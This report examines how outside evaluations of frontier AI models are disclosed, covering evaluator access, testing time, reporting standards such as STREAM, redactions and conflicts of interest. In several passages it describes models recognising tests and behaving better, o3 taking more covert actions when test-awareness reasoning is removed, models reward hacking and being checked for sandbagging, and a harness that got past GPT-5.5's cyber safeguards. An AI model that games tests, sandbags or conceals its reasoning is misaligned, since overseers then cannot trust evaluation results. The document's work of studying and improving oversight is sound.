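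Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators can run public benchmarks and familiar attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. This isn't always true, since METR reran tests within two weeks. The claim should be most accurate for new kinds of behaviour, for which nobody has a test ready.

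The compilation, quoting Anthropic's system card, reports that Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access, and Apollo's testing time was apparently shorter. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and it "decided to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

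If Anthropic had written only that Apollo Research, a respected evaluator, had access to two checkpoints before release, the statement would have been true, but a reader might have taken it as reassurance. Apollo's decision is more informative than a weak "no concern found" because it shows that an important question about the model was still open at release, though it is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

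METR examined Opus 4.6 after its release. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one of 3 March. With this extensive information, METR could test Anthropic's reasoning more thoroughly than UK AISI could in three days, but the review came too late to influence the release.

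Embedded assessments allow far more time. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, for example, lasted four months. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators can follow models and company practices over time, so the 20-day guideline for a single evaluation is a poor way to judge their work.

### What METR needed to take on trust

METR's work on GPT-5 is a useful example of disclosure because METR explained which parts of its conclusion depended on OpenAI. METR found that GPT-5, and modest further development of similar models, were unlikely to create a catastrophic risk by automating AI research or surviving independently of human control. It later wrote that it based this conclusion on its test results, its reading of the model's reasoning and assertions by OpenAI.

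METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to collect its assertions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, partly using AI, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also found many cases in which GPT-5 cheated on its tasks.

METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of the assurances. Each one supports a particular step in its argument:

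| OpenAI's assurance | What could go wrong if it were false |
|---|---|
| It did not artificially suppress relevant abilities in the model | METR's scores would be too low |
| It did not directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The model's written reasoning might look innocent when the model was misbehaving |
| It shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff could get more out of the model than METR did |
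| It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results | METR's conclusion would conflict with facts it had never seen |

METR states that it assumed these assurances from OpenAI were true and did not verify them. Readers who trust OpenAI on these points can accept the conclusion on the strength of METR's work; otherwise, they know which steps to doubt. A claim that "METR found low risk" would omit that the finding depends on these assurances.

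As worded, the last assurance would still be true if there were evidence that cast some doubt on METR's results without directly contradicting them. In the terms used by Charnock and colleagues, the assurances are minimal information about internal tests. An evaluator with the full internal reports could look for evidence of that kind itself.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that better access doesn't guarantee a firm result. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. But the model cheated so often that METR's estimate of the length of task it could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR listed its access in detail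 but did not give the dates or length of its testing.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. A clean result could then accurately describe the model's behaviour in the test but not in ordinary use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that black-box testing can't deal with this problem.

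In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model then took covert actions, meaning actions it concealed from its users or developers. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model's belief that it was in a test seems to have changed its behaviour. An evaluator who could only send prompts could not have run this experiment.

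Reading a model's chain of thought reveals that it knows it is being tested only when it mentions the test. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the chain of thought showed this awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that read the model's activations found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A drop in the rate of mentions could therefore mean that a model recognizes fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of the tests it recognizes.

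Models' awareness of being tested also seems to be growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put it at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Those are different models, so the figures are a rough guide to the trend. Anthropic's own audits also found a rise from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2.

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's activations. If a company can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo thinks outsiders should get an equivalent method. Apollo calls this package white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues would place the chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards at AL1, fine-tuning at AL2, and only full use of activations at AL3. Two specialists could therefore understand a claim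 of "white-box testing" quite differently.

Apollo tests models for this kind of deception and would benefit from deeper access, so it is not a neutral party. Its evidence does support the claim that prompts and replies alone aren't enough to judge whether a model would deceive its developer. The case for needing more than prompts and replies is weaker for other risks. A helpful-only model that tries to answer a virology question and gets it wrong probably doesn't know the answer, unless it is sandbagging. Signs in a model's activations that it is aware of being tested don't prove that it would have acted differently without that awareness. To find out, an evaluator has to suppress the awareness and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

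### Security and staff time

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deeper access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and full access to the internals could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. An evaluator could leak a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards, or misuse a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

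Charnock and colleagues reply that an evaluator can use many grey-box and white-box tools through an API, which keeps the weights on the company's servers. Companies can also set accounts to expire, log everything an evaluator does and keep the most sensitive work on their premises, as firms in other industries do. These measures should deal with most of the danger at AL2. The measures are less convincing for AL3, because some of the tools for protecting a model during white-box testing are still slow or awkward to use at scale.

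Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions hidden, or the tests lose their value. A company that could see the questions might train on them, even by accident. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the versions that let it read the model's reasoning came without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company does not store an evaluator's queries. METR therefore had to show OpenAI more of its tests to see more of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that safeguards for remote testing should protect evaluators as well as the company's data.

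Staff time is harder to find. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and check what evaluators are allowed to see, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms to reduce negotiation. They also argue that because companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burdens. This doesn't follow, since a company may find a week of black-box testing worthwhile but not a month of white-box testing.

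Short gaps between releases also leave less time for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about ten weeks apart. Testing the final checkpoint for 20 business days would have taken two-fifths of that time. Embedded evaluators could help by testing during development, so that less testing has to wait for the final version.

In its work on embedded evaluation, Apollo Research suggests that a third party can examine sensitive internals and keep them confidential by publishing only its conclusion. One reason Anthropic gives for admitting METR is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, such as details of its computing power and training. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment of evidence they will never see, so they need to know what it could examine.

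OpenAI agreed to give Apollo selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, along with computing power and contact with its researchers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and that its head of research, Alex Meinke, says OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Outside researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. If it can't, its right to describe the limits of its access should at least let readers tell an inconclusive assessment from one that found no problems.

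## What must be said about the method?

Evaluators with deep access and plenty of time can still choose a test that is too easy, too narrow or aimed at the wrong danger. Readers can judge whether the test was suitable only if they know the method. Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 60% on a biology test given by outside experts. The table shows how each of several hypothetical details would change what readers can conclude from that score.

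| Additional fact | What a score of 60% would then suggest |
|---|---|
| Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% | The model does little better than chance |
| Novices with internet access score 60% and virologists 90% | The model adds little to what a novice can already find |
| Novices score 30% and virologists 40% | The model does better than specialists on these questions |
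| The previous model scored 30% | Abilities are rising quickly, though readers still can't tell how dangerous they are |
| The model refused 40% of the questions and got the rest right | The model knows the material, and the score mostly measures its refusals |

A developer could reasonably cite a model's 60% score as a reason to release the model if virologists score 90%, but the same score could be a reason to add safeguards first if they score 40%. A developer that publishes only the 60% can draw either conclusion, and readers can't use the card to show that the conclusion is wrong.

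The number of questions matters too. A model that gets 20 out of 33 questions right scores 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 75%. A score of 60% on 300 questions has an interval of about 54% to 65%. Only the longer test is good evidence that the model beats a baseline of 50%. These intervals account only for the luck of which questions came up, not for a biased choice of questions or poor grading.

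Grading matters most when the answers are open-ended. One grader may reject a laboratory protocol because it omits a step, while another accepts it because an experienced reader would supply it. If two graders often disagree, the score depends partly on which one graded the answers.

### Connecting a score to a danger

A score is relevant to safety only if the test measures something an attacker would need. Evaluators make that connection with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where the AI model would help.

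In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Batalis suggests that readers ask what an evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. A high score on a multiple-choice test may likewise show only that a model can recognise the right answer. A model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Such tests can be well designed for their purpose and still not support a broader claim.

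### The STREAM standard

The most detailed standard for reporting method is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The team drew on an earlier checklist by one of its members and on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

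| Group | Criteria | What a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who or what did the grading, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques used to draw out its ability |
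| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How a described group of people performed, or why there was no such group and what the evaluators used instead |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

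A report scores one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum and nothing otherwise. For example, a report meets the minimum on test size by stating how many questions the model answered. If the evaluators used only part of a longer test, then to earn the full point the report must also state the length of the original test and how they chose the questions.

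The criterion on worrying scores requires the report to state, at a minimum, whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the report must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them and state whether the evaluators set them before running the test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a threat model in which a small group with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training tries to make a dangerous pathogen. Science undergraduates score 60% on their hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacked expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be some evidence that it had the ability and would call for further testing. On a test of 100 questions, one answer could change the conclusion, so readers need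 the uncertainty as well as the threshold.

McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper includes scores for human experts but the developer's report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. The rule is strict, but it lets readers find the evidence in one place.

STREAM measures only reporting, so a thorough account of a badly flawed test could earn full marks. The checklist also has no question about who ran the evaluation or who controlled publication. A developer could therefore meet all 28 criteria without naming the outsiders who ran the test.

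### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three researchers then met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

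They scored each test separately and did not give companies an overall score. The table gives the counts they report in the text, with partly and fully satisfied criteria added together.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols, with open-ended answers | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
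| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench tasks, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The gap between OpenAI's two scores is almost as large as the gap between Anthropic's best score and Google DeepMind's, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how well it described a particular test. The denominators vary because some criteria don't apply to every test.

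For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those, at least one test met it fully. (The count is probably 23, not 28, because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.) Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, all three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

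None of the reports satisfied the other seven criteria. Most notably, Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete description of results that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how different results would have combined to change its judgement.

Leaving out the test method can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when asked to pick a single correct answer, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real difference that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation because SecureBio published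 it after OpenAI's report.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it rivalled experts. The virology comparison probably overstates Gemini's performance, though, because the experts answered the test in a harder format than Gemini did.

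Anthropic reported a private test of Claude Opus 4 on 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions." It didn't provide a sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. With only 33 questions, the test also had a wide margin of error.

The study covers only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, and everyone who scored them had helped write the standard. Google DeepMind's report initially had only one analyst. The results also concern developers' reported tests in general, not just those that outsiders ran. Because the sample favoured detailed reports, typical reporting in spring 2025 was probably worse. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they didn't measure this. STREAM does not appear to have had a 2026 revision.

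### What each kind of claim requires

The advice on elicitation has become more specific since METR (2024) recommended that evaluators finish by reporting any red flags and attesting to the validity of the result. At the time, METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Two years later, OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations matched three kinds of claim to the set-up and evidence each requires. Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes.

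| Claim | Set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | The harness, elicitation, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | All of those, plus known limitations |
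| The safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the type of attacker in question | The behaviour tested, safeguard settings, attack strategy, harness and effort allowed |

The same test can support one of these claims and not another. Running every model in the same simple harness may make a comparison fair, but it may also prevent all of them from performing as well as they can. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general reporting template, also includes a question about which standardisation choices make a comparison fair.

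The budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes, can matter as much as the harness. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and wrote "the model could not complete the attack" would have misled readers unless the same sentence gave the budget.

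Weak elicitation can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. UK AISI's specialists found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that stored the method and reapplied it throughout a long conversation. A tester who typed prompts one at a time might have accurately reported that the safeguards held in their tests. Conversely, OpenAI warns that testers with too large a budget can overstate what a realistic attacker could do.

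Evaluators then need to check that the score measures what they intended. OpenAI lists five things that can distort it:

- **Reward hacking:** the model gets credit through a shortcut.
- **Refusals:** the model declines tasks it could complete.
- **Contamination:** the model saw the answers in training or can look them up.
- **Broken problems:** a task is impossible or the scoring is wrong.
- **Sandbagging:** the model underperforms on purpose.

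The way testers score reward hacking can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking.

A check for sandbagging can also be inconclusive. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is evidence against sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, while it found none in the comparison condition. A reader who saw only the scores would be more reassured than Apollo's evidence justifies.

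OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, which is sensible because many customers use the models that way. It also suggests an open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. That is more debatable, because one company's harness may suit its own models best. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, so it helps less with claims like Apollo's.

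### Do the companies follow their own advice?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, published three months after the playbook, describes test methods unevenly. Its account of Gray Swan's prompt-injection test covers much of what the playbook requires for a safeguard claim. But the attacks came from contests that ended months before the model's release, so they may not include the strongest attack on Astra. For its claim about external jailbreak testing, the card gives neither the attack strategy nor how much effort testers were allowed.

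Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, from tests of specific capabilities. It explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests someone built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". On this view, a reader who doesn't know the test has little reason to accept the claim.

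Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 came out before this advice and meets it only in part. In the summary, Anthropic names the earlier models it used for comparison and explains that it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. It also discloses that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in those tests. On AI research, however, it writes only that "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination". Unlike the Mythos 5.1 summary, this sentence doesn't name METR, whose own account of its work on Opus 5.5 gives some of the missing details.

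Anthropic's November card reports that test awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, a figure that depends on a scoring rule. cheema explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% covers only scores of 6 or more, where the evidence linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Scores from 2 to 5 could mean weak evidence or awareness that had no visible effect, so the model may have suspected a test in more than 43% of transcripts. cheema also finds Anthropic's wording confusing and its disclosure of the results incomplete.

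In the change log for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic also reports that a better checking process found 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked material blocked, the model still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. This correction is useful because readers now know that Anthropic looked for shortcuts and how much they affected the score.

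### Reasons to keep method private

Some details would be dangerous to publish. A full account of a biological weapons test might explain how to obtain a pathogen or complete a difficult step in producing it. A detailed description of an attack on a model's safeguards could help people repeat the attack.

Publishing a test can also ruin it. Once the questions are online, they may end up in the training data for later models, whose scores would then partly reflect memorization. Evaluators who have spent months writing a test have good reason to keep most of it private.

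Developers also have trade secrets. Their elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, and explaining why one model resembles another can reveal how they trained both. These reasons can justify leaving out particular details, but rarely the number of questions, the human baseline or the confidence interval.

### Redaction and private disclosure

Developers can often remove the sensitive part of a detail and keep the rest. In a sample question written for STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the genetic target and most of the answer. The remaining text still shows that the question requires a step-by-step protocol, lets the model assume a high-security laboratory, and is of about average difficulty for the test. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

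A stated reason helps readers judge a redaction. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a METR report on an OpenAI model. They covered details of the assurance checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Anthropic says it redacts its public Frontier Safety Roadmap to protect intellectual property and to keep details of its defences from attackers. Its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version. Because they are all part of Anthropic or its governance, their access provides less assurance than an outside reader's would.

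Developers can also give the full method to a regulator, as signatories to the EU's Code of Practice do with much of their evidence, but the public learns little unless the regulator comments publicly. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers show omitted details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the model report. A developer that does this loses no points for the omission.

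Technical methods could protect secrets during the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that outside evaluation must protect the privacy of both the developer and the evaluator, and they suggest using cryptography and secure hardware. For example, the developer could load its model and the evaluator could load its questions into a sealed part of a processor that runs the test and releases only the score, so neither would see the other's material. But someone would still need to explain to readers what the questions measured and why the score mattered.

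### Asking an outsider to check the redactions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a detailed example of an outsider vouching for a company's redactions. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report, the redacted version and other internal material, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

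METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and the status of internal research. Anthropic marked each one in the text, so readers could see that the other passages were complete.

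METR found the redactions justified on balance, but it recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing evidence on differences between models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. METR judged that only the redactions of that estimate and of the details about Opus 4.1 mattered to its assessment. Readers therefore learned which parts of the argument rested on evidence they couldn't see.

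METR approved the redactions but didn't accept every argument. It raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, and thought the model might be capable of misaligned reasoning that it didn't write down. METR still agreed that the risk was low. However, it could vouch only for material Anthropic chose to share, and it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist.

METR has since been more critical. In its *Updated Review* of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It agreed partly because of later evidence, including its own tests. A reader told only that METR "agreed with the conclusion" would have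 missed its criticism of the method.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but had removed nothing. The following month, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

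That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves readers relying heavily on METR's judgement, especially as METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The arrangement did allow METR to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

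The dispute was partly about how Anthropic summarised its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have used those words without revealing any of the evidence it wanted to protect.

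## Which disclosures would make a claim checkable?

METR could dispute Anthropic's wording in public because it had read the private figures and had the right to publish its own view. Readers of most testing claims don't know whether anyone is in that position. A claim is checkable if someone other than the developer has evidence that could contradict it, so a good record of outside testing should identify who has that evidence and what they could check. Several groups have proposed lists of what to disclose, but most were writing for evaluators, and vague claims about outside testing usually come from developers.

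### What the main proposals cover

The audit card, the template that Staufer and colleagues used to score evaluation reports, is the broadest of these proposals. It covers six features: who the evaluators are, what they evaluate, how they do it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and review. For each one, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations. A virology test, for instance, may assume that a model that answers written questions well could also help in a laboratory, and readers can dispute that assumption only if they know about it. The template also asks for "obsolescence criteria", the changes to a model after which the findings no longer apply.

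Staufer and colleagues based the template on 25 earlier works. By their scoring, 20 recommended reporting what the evaluators tested and 19 how they tested it, but only 12 recommended reporting on access and 11 on integrity. Evaluation reports and governance frameworks are weakest on the same two topics, so this weakness may come partly from the research literature.

The AEF-1 standard concentrates on those neglected topics. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which is a network of evaluators. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the standard's subjects as independence, access and transparency, and discloses that METR staff contributed to it, so evaluators helped write the rules for their own work. In its September 2026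 letter on embedded evaluators, the Forum cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms it wants. The letter also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, and for companies to have only a time-limited right to redact, restricted to critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.

Canada's AI Safety Institute gives more general advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses the institute. At a minimum, evaluators should report the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They can vary the detail by audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and the developer may need to know about every vulnerability to fix it.

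*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the narrowest proposal. Nine countries and the EU completed it in July 2026, and UK AISI describes it as the Network's first best-practice document. It covers existing tests that a computer grades, often with another AI model. It does not cover red-teaming, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results, so it would not apply to Gray Swan's prompt-injection attacks or Panoplia's laboratory trial.

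| Disclosure item | Audit card template | AEF-1 and the Forum's letter | Canadian guidance | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Expertise and background, which can be anonymous | Ownership, funding and staff ties | Relationship with the developer | No section on this |
| Object tested | Model or wider system, and what would make the findings obsolete | Not specified in the letter | Version, settings and prompts | Prompt format and settings |
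| Access | Type of access, and whether safeguards were on | Nature of the access | Not among the minimum items | No section on this |
| Time | Time available | AEF-1 treats 20 business days as a common minimum for substantially new systems | Not among the minimum items | No section on this |
| Method | Procedure and reasons for it | Methods | Measures, procedure and data | Purpose, choice of test and changes to the procedure |
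| Result | Interpretation of scores, with limitations | Findings and evidence | Scores with uncertainty and limits | Interpretation is out of scope |
| Control of publication | Not among the six features | Editorial control for the evaluator, limited redaction for the company | Conflicts of interest in reporting | No section on this |
| Who would publish | Evaluator or developer | Evaluator | Any evaluator, including a developer | Third-party evaluator |

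Method is the only item that all four proposals cover. Evaluation Cards, the general template from June 2026, also covers method through its question about which choices make a comparison fair. The proposals differ most on access and control of publication, both of which were absent from all five September 2026 claims.

None of the four proposals emphasises the evaluator's name much, probably because evaluators that publish their own reports name themselves anyway. But a developer that summarises someone else's test can easily leave the name out, and STREAM, the standard for developers' model reports, doesn't fill this gap.

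### AEF-1's questions about conflicts of interest

AEF-1 includes specific questions about conflicts of interest, and small differences in wording can change the answers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

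In METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own process disclosures as the source, so METR apparently told readers more than the question required. A conflict-of-interest check should catch talks like these, although they don't show that the evaluator went easy on Anthropic. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

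AEF-1 requires that the developer did not control the evaluator, but it does not expressly rule out control by one of the developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

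Bak-Coleman goes further and argues that the standard makes evaluations that the industry has captured look independent. Gaps in a checklist can't establish that. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which an honest evaluator could take to include a job offer. But a false answer to a precise question is easier to catch than neglect of a general duty, so the questions should cover recent jobs, past consulting and any offers under discussion.

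### A minimum record

Each of the seven disclosure items appears, at least in part, in two or more of the four proposals. A minimum record can therefore include all seven, with only a line or two on each.

| Disclosure item | Minimum entry | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The organisation's name, or the reason for withholding it, and its ties to the developer and competitors over the past four years | The evaluator confirms its role on its own website, and journalists look up investments and earlier jobs |
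| Object tested | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and any training after the test | Customers match the version identifier to the model they use, and the evaluator matches it to its logs |
| Access | A list of what the evaluator could use, change and read | The evaluator confirms the list, and a regulator compares it with the developer's access logs |
| Time | The start and end dates, and the date the developer received the findings | Anyone compares the dates with the release date, and the evaluator confirms them |
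| Method | The number and type of tasks, the scoring, the comparison group and the elicitation budget | A second evaluator repeats a sample, and a regulator reads any tasks that are too dangerous to publish |
| Result | The main findings, including unfavourable ones, with their uncertainty | The evaluator compares the developer's summary with its own report |
| Control of publication | Who could edit, redact or block the evaluator's account, and whether they did | The evaluator confirms the terms, and a regulator reads the contract and the unredacted report |

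Anyone can do some of these checks. For example, a reader can quickly see whether testing ended before release if the record gives both dates. The other checks depend on an evaluator that is free to speak or a regulator that has time to investigate.

A matching version identifier is limited evidence that the tested and released systems are the same, because a developer can change the filters or the system prompt without renaming the model. A regulator could compare the weights more reliably with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer would give the evaluator the hash of the checkpoint when testing began, and the regulator would later compute one from the released weights. Comparing the two would show whether the weights had changed, though a match would show that the evaluator tested the released weights only if its queries had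 gone to that checkpoint.

The evaluator's confirmation is useful only if the evaluator would object to a misleading summary. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe them risk losing that access or facing legal threats. An evaluator with the right to correct a developer may therefore keep quiet. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

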